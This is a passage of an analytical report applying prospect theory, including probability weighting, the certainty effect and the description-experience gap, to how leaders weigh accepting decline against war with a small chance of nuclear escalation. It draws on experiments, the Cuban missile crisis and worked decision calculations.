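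The amounts also affect whether certainty can change the choice. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated what a person who follows prospect theory would do in 3,645 versions of the test. The person switched in only 383 of them, or about one in ten, and in all of those the sure amount was within 20 percent of the gamble's average. When one option was much better than the other, the extra weight on certainty was too small to change the choice. Although the calculation used gains and one set of weights, the logic should carry over to losses. Certainty can decide a close choice between decline and war, but it is a poor explanation of a war that the leader expected to be far worse than decline.

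Two of the experiments in Blavatskyy and colleagues' collection tested politicians. In one, 10 of 46 members of parliament switched in the direction of the common-ratio effect and 6 in the opposite direction. Of 102 students who faced the same choice for real money, 37 switched in the direction of the effect and 8 in the opposite direction. In the other experiment, 7 of 32 politicians showed the effect and 3 showed its reverse. Neither result for politicians was statistically significant. These results do not support assuming that leaders respond to certainty as strongly as students do. They also do not prove that politicians are immune, because the samples are small and the problems involved gains rather than losses.

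The exact form of the weighting is also unsettled. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) varied the amounts and probabilities widely and found patterns that no prominent model explains. They propose a new model based on the "upside potential" of a gamble. Until someone tests that model further, an analyst has good reason to try several sets of weights instead of relying on one formula.

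### Probability weighting as a response to complexity

Another group of critics accepts that people choose as if they weighted probabilities but doubts that risk is the cause. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes each held a loss of $25 and the other ten held nothing. In the lottery version, the participant received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the "mirror" version, the participant received the average of all the boxes, which for this set was a certain loss of $22.50.

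A mirror contains no risk, so any value other than the average is a mistake. Participants made much the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries. They treated sets with many losing boxes as less bad than their average, and sets with few losing boxes as worse. Those who showed the pattern strongly with mirrors also tended to show it strongly with lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like probability weighting is a mistake people make when an option is hard to evaluate. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber have a related explanation, cognitive uncertainty, in which people who are unsure what an option is worth to them move towards a middling answer and so respond too little to differences in probability.

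On this view, a sure loss of 3,000 gets its full weight partly because it is simple. A state's decline is rarely so simple. A leader may be certain that it will come and still find it hard to judge, because it will consist of many small concessions over ten or twenty years. If Oprea is right, certainty could add much less weight to such a decline than to the loss of a single sum of money. The loss of one named province or naval base would be easier to grasp, so certainty might still add its full extra weight.

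Several researchers dispute Oprea's evidence. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, re-analysed the data and found that 75 percent of participants made errors on the comprehension questions. The similarity between lotteries and mirrors came largely from this group. The other 25 percent mostly valued mirrors at their average and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Another comment, *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility of Preference Elicitation Mechanisms* (2025), reports that 55 percent of participants put a lower value on 90 boxes of $25 than on 10 boxes of $25, which suggests that many were confused or answering at random.

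Oprea replied that the findings still hold on average among participants who made no comprehension errors, and that the critics' results depend on using medians. Simonsohn (2025) defended the use of medians in *"Complexity" 2*. Averages are sensitive to a few extreme answers, and medians can hide what a large minority does, so the two sides can read the same data differently. The comprehension errors are a more serious problem because they make it doubtful that complexity explains most of probability weighting, though it may well explain some.

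The dispute matters less for predicting a decision than for trying to change it. Both sides agree that people value risky lotteries roughly as prospect theory describes, so their predictions should be similar. But a leader who overweights certainty by mistake might correct the error after seeing the options more clearly, while one who actually minds a sure loss more would not.

### What an analyst may assume

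An analyst can safely assume that groups of people are more willing to gamble when the smaller loss is certain than when both losses are only possible. The evidence is more limited for losses than for gains, but it points the same way in every country Ruggeri and colleagues studied. The analyst can't safely assume that a particular leader shares this tendency, or that it is large. The analyst should start by assuming that certainty adds nothing to the loss, then ask how much it would have to add to change the choice.

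In the earlier example, decline was a sure loss of 100 and war carried a 75 percent chance of losing 140. If the leader feels losses in proportion to their size, war becomes preferable once the weight on that 75 percent chance falls below about 0.71. This is a small distortion, so the certainty effect is a plausible reason for choosing war. If the loss from a failed war were 200 instead, the weight would have to fall below 0.50. The average loss from war would then be 150, which is 50 percent more than the loss from decline. If the leader still chose to fight, an analyst should look first for a mistake in the listed outcomes or for another motive.

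## Judging how leaders weigh a small chance of nuclear war

A leader who gives extra weight to a sure decline may still refuse to fight because the war could turn nuclear. How much weight the leader will give that small chance is hard to predict. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted", because people have trouble comprehending extreme probabilities.

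### Two experiments with very small chances of loss

In Problem 14′ of the 1979 paper, 72 people chose between a sure loss of 5 Israeli pounds and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. Both options had an average loss of 5 pounds, but 83 percent chose the sure loss. In Problem 3′, nearly everyone had gambled to avoid a sure loss. Diminishing sensitivity cannot explain the caution in Problem 14′, because it makes losing 5,000 feel less than a thousand times as bad as losing 5. If diminishing sensitivity applied here, people must have given the one-in-a-thousand chance a decision weight of more than 0.001.

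In Problem 8′, 66 people chose between a 0.2 percent chance of losing 3,000 and a 0.1 percent chance of losing 6,000, and 70 percent preferred the smaller loss. When the probabilities were 90 and 45 percent, 92 percent preferred the larger, less likely loss. With tiny probabilities, people seem to look at the size of the loss and pay little attention to one chance being double the other. Halving a very small probability therefore reduces the weight people give it by less than half. A leader who fears escalation may not be much reassured by a plan that cuts the chance from 0.2 to 0.1 percent.

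People value removing a risk completely much more than reducing it. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 Stanford students to imagine an insurance policy that was barely worth its price, then offered a version at half the premium. If damage occurred, there was a 50 percent chance that the customer would pay the other half and receive full cover, and a 50 percent chance that the company would refund the payment and cover nothing. Expected utility theory implies that anyone averse to risk should want this version, but 80 percent of the students refused it.

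Accepting decline should therefore appeal most to a leader who believes it removes the danger of nuclear war altogether. That belief may be wrong, since a state that falls behind still faces a nuclear-armed rival. A leader who expects to fight later sees some nuclear danger in both options and has less reason to treat decline as the safe one.

Neither problem shows people ignoring a small chance. Kahneman and Tversky say people can do this when they simplify their options before comparing them, because they may discard a very unlikely event. They also suggest a lower limit on the weight people can give an event once they take it into account. A leader might therefore ignore a 1-in-10,000 chance or treat it much like a 1-in-1,000 chance. Kahneman and Tversky don't give a probability at which people start to pay attention, so the analyst has to look for signs in the leader's own behaviour of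 whether the leader is ignoring the chance.

### Telling overweighting from overestimating

The people in Problem 14′ knew the odds, so they could overweight the chance of loss but not overestimate it. A leader has to estimate the chance of nuclear war before weighing it, and Kahneman and Tversky note that overestimating and overweighting may both increase the influence of a rare event.

A good story can make nuclear war seem more likely. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, cites an experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous in which people judged a nuclear war that followed a conflict between the Soviet Union and NATO to be more likely than a nuclear war of any kind. That can't be right, because the second category includes the first. Breaking a danger into its parts has a similar effect, according to Hertwig and Wulff (2021),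 in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*. A briefing that goes through a dozen routes to nuclear war could make it seem more likely without containing any new intelligence.

People can also give a high estimate of the risk of nuclear war and do little about it. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall 2022) reports that in two surveys in 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at close to 50 percent. Yet in mid-2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Americans named inflation as the most serious problem facing the country. When researchers in the 1980s asked people why they had not chosen nuclear war as the most important danger, the most common answer was that it was a worry for the distant future. Ranking problems in a survey is different from choosing between two policies, so this is only loose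 evidence of underweighting, but it does show that an analyst cannot infer a leader's decision from the leader's estimate alone.

Leaders show how likely they think nuclear war is by what they say about the odds, and how much weight they give that chance by what they would give up to reduce it. Suppose new intelligence persuades a leader that the chance of escalation is 1 percent rather than 5 percent. If the leader then becomes much more willing to fight, they had been cautious largely because of the higher estimate. If they remain almost as cautious, they either overweight small chances or consider nuclear war so bad that even a 1 percent chance is too much.

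### Learning the odds from a description or from experience

Most experiments on probability weighting tell people the odds. People who have to learn the odds from experience often choose differently, a difference called the *description-experience gap*. In a 2004 paper, *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 Israeli students choices with small real payoffs. Half read the outcomes and probabilities. The others could press two buttons on a screen as often as they liked, seeing one outcome at a time, before choosing which button to play for money.

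One choice was between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent took the sure loss, compared with 28 percent of those who had pressed the buttons. Across the experiment's six choices, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

This happened mainly because people stopped pressing early, after a median of 15 presses per problem. In small samples, most people see a rare event less often than its probability would predict. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10 percent chance of loss, 392 of them will see the loss once or not at all, and 323 will see it more than twice. In the experiment, 78 percent of the samples contained the rare event less often than expected.

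Students who learned the odds from experience were also less willing to gamble to avoid a sure loss. When the choice was between losing 3 points for certain and an 80 percent chance of losing 4, 72 percent of the students who read the odds gambled, compared with 44 percent of those who had pressed the buttons. Here the rare event was the 20 percent chance of losing nothing. A leader who judges by experience may therefore discount the chance of nuclear war, which favours fighting, but also a slim chance that war would prevent the decline, which favours peace.

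*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) analysed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found a smaller gap than earlier work. The gap averaged 18.7 percentage points when one option was safe and 7 points when both were risky. The larger figure is the better guide to a leader who treats decline as certain. Small samples were again the largest cause, but some of the gap remained even when people had seen the rare event about as often as its true probability implied.

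People who have experienced a rare event may overweight it. *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices* (Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, 2025) cites two analyses that used the frequencies people had seen instead of the true odds. Both found that people overweighted rare events, more strongly after experience than after a description. Experience seems to make people neglect a rare event mainly when it has not yet happened, as is the case for every leader considering a war between nuclear powers.

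Tiede and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people chose between one option they had read about and another they had sampled. They found no difference in how people weighted probabilities in the two options. This choice is closer to that of a leader who has dealt with a rival for years but knows nuclear war only from briefings, so the result is a reason to doubt that experience always outweighs description. However, a leader's experience and briefings often concern the same danger. According to Hertwig and Wulff, experience then often takes precedence over a warning, and warnings have less effect after a run of safe outcomes. A first briefing on escalation will therefore probably affect a new leader more than one who has already come through several crises.

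### Why nobody can sample nuclear war

The United States used nuclear weapons in 1945, when no other country had them, but nuclear powers have never used them against each other. Leaders therefore have no past cases from which to estimate the risk. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* compares the 66 years after 1955 to 66 tosses of a coin that landed on tails every time, where heads would have meant nuclear war. If the risk had been 1 percent a year, the chance of 66 years without nuclear war would still have been about 51 percent. At 4 percent a year, it would have been about 7 percent. The record is evidence against a very high annual risk, but leaders cannot use it to tell a risk of 1 percent from one of 1 in 10,000.

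A longer record would help only slowly, because at a risk of 1 percent a year it takes 69 years to reach an even chance of seeing one nuclear war. Leaders hold office for far less time than that, and a leader who did see a nuclear war might not be able to act on what they learned.

Hellman's solution is to study near misses. Before its fatal accident in 2000, the supersonic airliner Concorde had a perfect safety record. But its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the 2000 crash, a burst tyre again led to a ruptured tank, this time followed by a fire. Nuclear near misses can provide similar evidence of danger even though each ended safely.

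People often worry less about a risk after it has repeatedly failed to cause disaster. Rendall recalls that NASA officials became more relaxed about small flaws in the space shuttle after many successful flights, until *Challenger* was destroyed in 1986. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that South Koreans pay little attention to the tests and threats because decades of them have passed without war. That calm may be reasonable, since a test is not an attack, but it becomes neglect if people react the same way to preparations for an actual war.

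A frightening experience can make people cautious for a time. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of young drivers who braked, accelerated and turned less sharply after a severe collision. The effect lasted at least two months, but risky driving increased again in the third month. A leader may likewise be most cautious just after a nuclear scare, so it helps to know when the last one happened.

None of the experiments fully matches nuclear war, because in all of them the experimenter knows the true probability. Hertwig and Wulff say that research on the description-experience gap does not address dangers that people know neither from experience nor from a description of their odds. An adviser can give a leader a probability of nuclear war, and the leader may then overweight it as people do in Problem 14′. But that number is a guess, and a leader who distrusts it may disregard it.

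### Images, wording and the number of dead

People judge a danger to be greater when it is shocking and they can picture it. Nuclear war is shocking, but Rendall notes that many people may have no concrete image of it. In 2019, about a quarter of young Russians could not name a time when anyone had used the bomb. McDermott argues that fading memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki remove an emotional safeguard. A leader who has seen the effects of nuclear weapons, or has rehearsed a nuclear crisis in detail, should therefore dread nuclear war more than one who has only read casualty estimates.

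Vague wording makes a small chance of nuclear war easier to ignore. A leader who hears that escalation "cannot be ruled out" has no figure to overweight and can treat the chance as zero, although a frightened leader may take the same words as a serious warning. A risk is also easier to dismiss when it is stated over a short period. A risk of 1 percent a year is less than 0.003 percent a day, but about 57 percent over an 85-year lifetime. Researchers have tested how officials respond to numerical probabilities, but the results are more useful for changing a decision than for predicting one.

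*Psychic numbing* is the weakening of people's emotional response to each additional death as the number of victims grows. Rendall cites a study in which people judged a war with eight times as many deaths as another to be only twice as large. If emotional response followed the same pattern, a war with a thousand times as many deaths would seem only ten times as bad.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic and colleagues, 2026, *Texas National Security Review*) reports a survey of 2,957 American adults that looked for numbing. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States expected to win. They could continue it or end it with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Some read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and others that it would kill 2 million. The number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued ranged from 100 to 40,000, and some participants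 read no figure for these deaths.

Support for the strike fell only from 31.6 percent to 27.6 percent when the number of people it would kill rose from 100,000 to 2 million. American deaths had much more influence. Support for the strike that would kill 100,000 rose from 13.8 percent when participants read no figure for American losses to 50 percent when they read that 40,000 American soldiers would die.

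Support also depended on which options people saw. Slovic and colleagues later offered both strikes to everyone. Among people who had first seen only the larger strike, total support for using nuclear weapons rose from 27.6 to 40 percent, because the smaller strike looked moderate beside the larger one. Military staff who present a leader with several nuclear options could unintentionally make the leader more willing to use one.

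These experiments measured willingness to use nuclear weapons and stated no probability of escalation, so they cannot show how people weight a small chance of suffering a nuclear attack. The participants were also ordinary citizens, and they were far from numb to the deaths of their own country's soldiers. Numbing is therefore more likely to cause neglect when a leader expects the weapons to fall on the rival or on an ally's territory than when the leader's own cities are at risk. The analysis should treat numbing as a smaller loss, because it changes how bad the deaths feel but not their probability.

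McDermott adds two biases that can lead leaders to overlook nuclear danger. The first is that people who have to justify a decision tend to rely on one overriding value, such as protecting their own citizens, and may then accept enormous harm to serve it. The second is overconfidence, which leads leaders to expect a quick victory. Vladimir Putin expected the war in Ukraine to last three days, and a leader who expects so short a war has little reason to think about what might happen in the second year. McDermott considers both biases more dangerous in rulers who face few institutional limits and choose advisers for their loyalty. The argument is plausible, but it rests mostly on general research into judgement, with little direct evidence on nuclear decisions.

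### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and the military prepared to invade. The crisis ended on 28 October, when Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and, privately, to remove American missiles from Turkey.

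*The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) reports that hawks and doves both thought a deliberate nuclear war was extremely unlikely. The United States had about 17 times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, so Khrushchev had strong reasons not to start a war. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work shaped American thinking about deterrence, expected a Soviet humiliation and could not understand why Kennedy's circle was so anxious. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, feared instead a conventional war over Cuba that would become nuclear although nobody wanted it to.

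Schelling and McNamara were thus concerned with the probabilities of two different events. Two people who would give the same weight to the same odds can still differ if one dismisses the chance that a rival will choose nuclear war and the other worries about losing control. An analyst who records only that one was confident and the other afraid will mistake a disagreement about how wars start for a difference in probability weighting.

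James Blight, whose work Katzenstein discusses, argues that at the height of the crisis the leaders stopped manipulating the *probability* of nuclear war and began to fear its *possibility*. This resembles the jump in weight that prospect theory predicts when a probability rises just above zero. But Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. If he believed that at the time, he had good reason to be cautious without overweighting the chance of war.

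The early discussions are a better example of neglect. Hellman notes that most participants, including Kennedy, at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons, but the participants gave little thought to that possibility. The danger was missing from the outcomes they considered, so they could not give it any weight. During the week that Kennedy kept the crisis secret, he and some of his advisers came to see the danger of attacking and turned to the blockade.

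McNamara learned about the battlefield weapons at a conference in 1992. He also learned that 40,000 Soviet troops had been on the island, four times the American estimate. He then said that an invasion would have brought "a 99 percent probability" of nuclear war. This figure is not evidence of what he believed in 1962, because it depends on facts that Washington did not have then. Blight also warns that people who live through a crisis later forget how confused and frightened they were. Recordings and minutes made at the time are therefore better evidence of a leader's estimate than memoirs and interviews.

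Some routes to war were too strange for anyone to have predicted. On 25 October a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, thinking it was an intruder, and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, signalling that nuclear war had begun, and pilots started down the runway before an officer drove out to stop them. Yet soon after the crisis Schelling told the film director Stanley Kubrick that he could think of no plausible path to nuclear war. As in Plous's experiment, how easily someone could tell a convincing story was a poor guide to the odds.

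### How far estimates of nuclear risk disagree

Hellman puts the risk of a major nuclear war on the order of 1 percent a year. Katzenstein cites the statistician Nate Silver's assumption of about 0.35 percent. Rendall says only that the annual risk is probably closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that deterrence makes the probability close to zero. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and collects 60 historical incidents, but does not estimate the probability because that would require too much guesswork.

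| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Major nuclear war, in any one year | On the order of 1% |
| Silver | Large-scale nuclear war, in any one year | About 0.35% |
| Rendall | Nuclear war, in any one year | Nearer 1 in 100 than 1 in a million |
| Waltz | Nuclear war under deterrence | Near zero |
| Kennedy | War, during the 1962 crisis | One in three to even |
| McNamara, in 1992 | Nuclear war, if the United States had invaded Cuba | 99% |

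Silver's and Hellman's figures differ by a factor of about three, which is not much for this subject, and imply risks of about 3 and 10 percent over ten years. Researchers disagree more deeply about how close past crises came to disaster. Baum and colleagues contrast one study that found many close calls with another that found none since the Second World War.

By some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo while American ships were dropping depth charges, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Hellman thinks that if those accounts are right, 25 percent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the submarine would have used the torpedo. But Baum and colleagues also cite an account in which the captain never came close to doing so.

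Annual estimates also greatly understate the risk of attacking a nuclear-armed rival, because they average over many quiet years. Hellman thinks the worst month of the 1962 crisis probably accounted for more than 10 percent of all the nuclear risk of those 66 years, but only 0.13 percent of the time. The risk in that month would then have been more than 75 times the average. A leader deciding whether to attack instead needs the chance of escalation if war begins and the chance of nuclear war if the state accepts decline.

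### Whether a catastrophe fits the value function

A critic might object that prospect theory cannot be applied to nuclear war, because its value function comes from choices about modest sums of money and it seems absurd to extend the function's diminishing sensitivity to the destruction of a country.

Kahneman and Tversky made an exception for this kind of case, saying that diminishing sensitivity applies to losses "unless the larger loss is intolerable". A person's aversion to loss might rise sharply, for example, near the amount that would force the sale of the family home. They offered the exception as a comment on special circumstances and did not measure how people value ruinous losses.

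A leader's refusal to risk nuclear war is weaker evidence of overweighting than a similar choice about money. In Problem 14′, most people chose a sure loss of 5 Israeli pounds over a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. They must have overweighted that chance if losing 5,000 felt less than a thousand times as bad as losing 5. This assumption is reasonable for a loss of 5,000 pounds, which was less than two months' income for a typical family, but it is not safe for nuclear war. A leader who regards nuclear war as intolerable may refuse a 1 percent chance of it while giving that chance a weight of exactly 0.01. An analyst who assumes both that the leader finds nuclear war intolerable and that the leader overweights its probability may therefore count the same caution twice.

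A stronger version of the objection treats nuclear war as infinitely bad, so that any increase in its probability outweighs every other consideration. Leaders do not behave that way. Kennedy agreed with his advisers that the missiles in Cuba did not change the military balance, yet he risked a confrontation to remove them. Nuclear-armed states also run some risk of war every year for the sake of deterrence. Their leaders may be ignoring the risk, but Kennedy evidently was not. It makes more sense to treat nuclear war as a very large but finite loss and to try several values, including the 2,000 used in the earlier table.

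Decline can also seem intolerable. A leader who expects it to end his regime or his life may feel that nuclear war could add little to the loss. Similarly, McDermott suggests that a narcissistic leader with a terminal illness might not be deterred by the prospect of killing everyone else too. The danger of escalation has little influence on such a leader's choice, even if he estimates its probability accurately and gives it a high decision weight.

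### A checklist for a particular leader

The analyst should answer these questions from records made before the decision.

1. **Which nuclear danger did the leader consider?** Look separately for a deliberate attack by the rival, escalation from a conventional war, and accident or loss of control. If one is missing, restore it to the list of outcomes before discussing its weight.
2. **Did the leader have a figure?** A stated probability that the leader accepted makes overweighting more likely. A phrase such as "a remote possibility", with no follow-up question, points towards neglect.
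3. **What period and condition did the figure cover?** Neglect is more likely if the leader saw a daily or annual average than if the leader saw the chance of escalation once fighting began.
4. **What did the leader conclude from earlier crises?** Someone who says that the rival always backs down is treating safe endings as evidence of safety. Someone who talks about how nearly control was lost is more likely to give the danger weight, especially soon after a scare.
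5. **Could the leader picture the result?** Personal memories, visits to damaged cities and realistic exercises make dread more likely. Casualty totals alone do not, particularly if the dead would be foreigners.
6. **What did the leader give up to reduce the risk?** Delaying an attack, accepting a worse military position or opening a private channel to the rival is better evidence of concern than a speech about the horrors of nuclear war. If the plans contain no such measure, the danger probably had little influence.
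7. **Could a high estimate or an intolerable loss explain the caution?** If so, there is no need to assume overweighting as well.

The answers may conflict. Kennedy's early support for an invasion suggests that he neglected the small chance of nuclear war, and his later choice of a blockade suggests that he overweighted it, so the date of each piece of evidence matters. If the evidence from the day of the decision still conflicts, the analyst should calculate the choice twice, once giving nuclear war no weight and once giving it more weight than its probability warrants.

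## Calculating which option a leader would prefer

After listing the outcomes and studying how the leader treats certainty and nuclear danger, an analyst can calculate which option the leader would prefer. The calculation needs one formula for how bad each loss feels to the leader and another for how much weight the leader gives each probability. Tversky and Kahneman published both formulas in 1992, along with typical parameter values.

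### The two formulas

The value of losing an amount x is:

v(−x) = −λ × x^β

The exponent β sets the strength of diminishing sensitivity. If it is 1, losing twice as much feels twice as bad. The median in the 1992 experiment was 0.88, which makes a doubled loss feel 1.84 times as bad. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion and had a median of 2.25. It doesn't affect the choice in the example, because every outcome is a loss or no change. The scores below therefore omit λ and use x^0.88, and the leader prefers the option with the lower score.

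The weighting formula for a loss with probability p is:

w(p) = p^δ ÷ [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

If δ is 1, every weight equals its probability. The median for losses was 0.69, which gives these weights:

| Probability of the loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 6.2% |
| 25% | 29.4% |
| 50% | 45.4% |
| 75% | 62.6% |
| 100% | 100% |

The medians come from 25 graduate students, who chose repeatedly between gambles and lists of sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. The largest possible loss was $400. With these medians, a sure loss of $100 is as bad as a 64 percent chance of losing $200. When the chance of a loss was at least one half, 87 percent of the students' choices were risk-seeking, favouring the gamble over a sure loss equal to its average. When the chance was 10 percent or less, 80 percent of the choices favoured the sure loss. The same people therefore showed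 both of the tendencies that act on a declining state.

Tversky and Kahneman found that the weighting formula fitted well for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent. The chance of nuclear war in the example is below 5 percent, where the students' answers were erratic. The students treated a 1 percent chance of losing $200 as equivalent to a sure loss of $3, but a 1 percent chance of losing $400 as equivalent to a sure loss of $14. With an exponent of 0.88, the first answer implies a weight of about 2.5 percent and the second about 5.2 percent.

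### Weighting several outcomes

When an option has several possible losses, an analyst using the 1992 version of the theory assigns weights cumulatively, starting from the worst. The worst loss gets the weight of its own probability. For the next worst, the analyst adds its probability to that of the worst loss, finds the weight of the total, and subtracts the weight already assigned to the worst loss.

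Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with the roll of a die, where a player who rolls 5, 3 or 1 loses that many dollars. Each loss has a probability of one in six, or 16.7 percent. With the 1992 median, the $5 loss gets a weight of 23.1 percent. The chance of losing at least $3 is one in three, which gets a weight of 34.9 percent, so the $3 loss gets the difference, 11.9 percent. The $1 loss gets 10.5 percent by the same method. The worst loss counts about twice as much as either of the others, although all three are equally likely.

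The original theory weighted each probability separately, so the result depended on how finely the analyst divided the outcomes. Suppose an analyst splits the 75 percent chance of a failed war into defeat on land and defeat at sea, each with a probability of 37.5 percent and a loss of 140. The weights for the two defeats add up to 75.2 percent, compared with 62.6 percent for the undivided outcome. The increase changes the leader's choice from war to decline, unless the analyst assumes that people combine the two defeats before weighting them. Cumulative weights give the same result however the analyst divides the outcomes.

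Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, measured how people's weights changed when an outcome moved up or down the ranking and found no evidence that they changed, which is a serious challenge to the cumulative rule. The choice of rule makes little difference in the example, where a war with a 2 percent nuclear risk scores 93.7 with cumulative weights and 97.3 with separate ones. An analyst with a long list of outcomes should calculate the score both ways.

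### Solving the example without nuclear risk

In the first version of the earlier example, decline is a sure loss of 100. War has a 25 percent chance of no loss and a 75 percent chance of losing 140. The analyst can add the parts of prospect theory one at a time.

1. **Average loss.** Decline costs 100 and war costs 0.75 × 140 = 105. Decline is better.
2. **Value function only.** The loss of 100 becomes 100^0.88 = 57.5, and the loss of 140 becomes 77.4. With the true probability, war scores 0.75 × 77.4 = 58.0. Decline is still better, but only just.
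3. **Value function and decision weights.** Decline keeps its full weight and its score of 57.5. The 75 percent chance of failure gets a weight of 0.626, so war scores 0.626 × 77.4 = 48.5. The leader now prefers war.

Only the weights changed between the second and third steps, so with the 1992 medians the weighting alone reverses the choice. The common-ratio test checks whether the certainty of decline causes this reversal. When both probabilities of loss are cut to a quarter of their original values, decline becomes a 25 percent chance of losing 100, and war becomes an 18.75 percent chance of losing 140. The weights are 0.294 for decline and 0.247 for war, and the scores are 16.9 and 19.1. The leader again prefers decline, which has the lower score.

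Subproportionality produces the reversal here, as it did in the 1979 loss problems. A failed war feels 34 percent worse than decline. The sure loss has 60 percent more weight than the 75 percent chance, which is more than enough to offset that difference. But the 25 percent chance has only 19 percent more weight than the 18.75 percent chance, which is not enough to offset it.

### Adding the risk of nuclear war

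The second version moves 2 percentage points of probability from ordinary failure to a nuclear war with a loss of 2,000. The value of that loss is 803.4. Nuclear war is the worst outcome, so the analyst weights it first. Its 2 percent probability gets a weight of 0.062 and adds 50.1 to the score. Ordinary failure gets the remaining 0.564 of the 0.626 weight and adds 43.6. War now scores 93.7, compared with 57.5 for decline.

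A leader who ignores the nuclear risk and counts those cases as ordinary failures still gives war a score of 48.5 and chooses to fight.

The break-even risk is the probability of nuclear war at which the leader is indifferent between the two options. Without nuclear risk, the loss from war is 9.1 smaller than the loss from decline. If a nuclear war replaces an ordinary failure, the loss rises from 77.4 to 803.4, a difference of 726. War therefore loses its advantage when nuclear war has a weight of 9.1 ÷ 726, or 1.25 percent. If the leader weights the risk at face value, the break-even risk is also 1.25 percent. If the leader overweights it according to the 1992 formula, the break-even risk is only 0.18 percent, or about 1 in 560.

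Overweighting changes the leader's choice only if the leader estimates the risk at between 0.18 and 1.25 percent. If the estimate is lower, the leader fights even while overweighting the risk. If it is higher, the leader accepts decline even without overweighting the risk, and would fight only after ignoring or substantially underweighting it. A refusal to fight is therefore evidence of overweighting only if the leader's estimate was within that range.

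These calculations assume that accepting decline removes the nuclear danger. If decline carried a 1 percent chance of the same nuclear war, its score would rise from 57.5 to 87.1, close to the 93.7 for a war with twice that risk. The first percentage point of risk has a weight of 4.0 percent, and the second adds only 2.3 percentage points.

The break-even risk also depends on the assumed loss of 2,000. If nuclear war were ten times worse, the break-even risk would fall to 0.15 percent with probabilities taken at face value and to about 1 in 12,000 with overweighting. The second number is too far outside the range of the experiments to be reliable, so it suggests only that the leader would refuse almost any risk he or she noticed. With the probability fixed at 2 percent and overweighted, the leader would reject war even if nuclear war were only about 4.7 times as bad as decline.

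### Varying the estimates

The 1992 medians were early estimates from a small group. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. The average exponent for losses was about 0.71, which means stronger diminishing sensitivity than in 1992. Estimates vary widely, and about 24 percent of those for losses are above 1, so for these each further unit of loss hurts more than the last. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) cites a recent estimate of 0.975.

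The table repeats the calculation with several settings. Scores are comparable only within a row, because changing the exponent changes the whole scale.

| Settings | Decline | War without nuclear risk | War with 2% nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 medians | 57.5 | 48.5 | 93.7 |
| Exponent 0.88, true probabilities | 57.5 | 58.0 | 72.5 |
| Exponent 0.71, 1992 weights | 26.3 | 20.9 | 32.6 |
| Exponent 0.71, true probabilities | 26.3 | 25.1 | 28.8 |
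| Exponent 0.975, 1992 weights | 89.1 | 77.5 | 172.9 |
| Averages from Imai and colleagues | 26.3 | 22.5 | 34.7 |
| 1992 medians, failed war costs 180 | 57.5 | 60.5 | 104.5 |

A leader who takes the 2 percent nuclear risk into account prefers decline in every row. Without that risk, the leader prefers war in every row that uses decision weights, except the one in which a failed war brings a loss of 180. Above a loss of about 170, the extra weight on certainty can't make up for the larger loss, so the leader prefers decline.

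The reason the leader chooses war is more sensitive to the exponent than the choice itself is. With true probabilities, the leader switches to war when the exponent falls below a threshold of about 0.855. The 1992 median is only about 0.03 above that threshold, and the claim that weighting alone causes the war depends on this small difference. The average from Imai and colleagues is well below the threshold. With an exponent of 0.71, diminishing sensitivity is enough to make the leader choose war, and the certainty effect only strengthens that preference. The weights still matter in the common-ratio test, where they explain why the leader accepts decline in the scaled-down version.

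Estimates of the exponent also vary with the experimental method. In the meta-analysis, studies that used lists of sure amounts, much as Tversky and Kahneman did, produced exponents about 0.25 higher than studies that asked people to choose between two options. A leader choosing between war and decline faces something more like the second task, which is a reason to try lower exponents. Imai and colleagues warn against treating this difference as causal, because the studies also differed in other ways. After accounting for known differences between studies, they still could not explain about half of the variation in the exponent and nearly four-fifths of the variation in sensitivity to probability.

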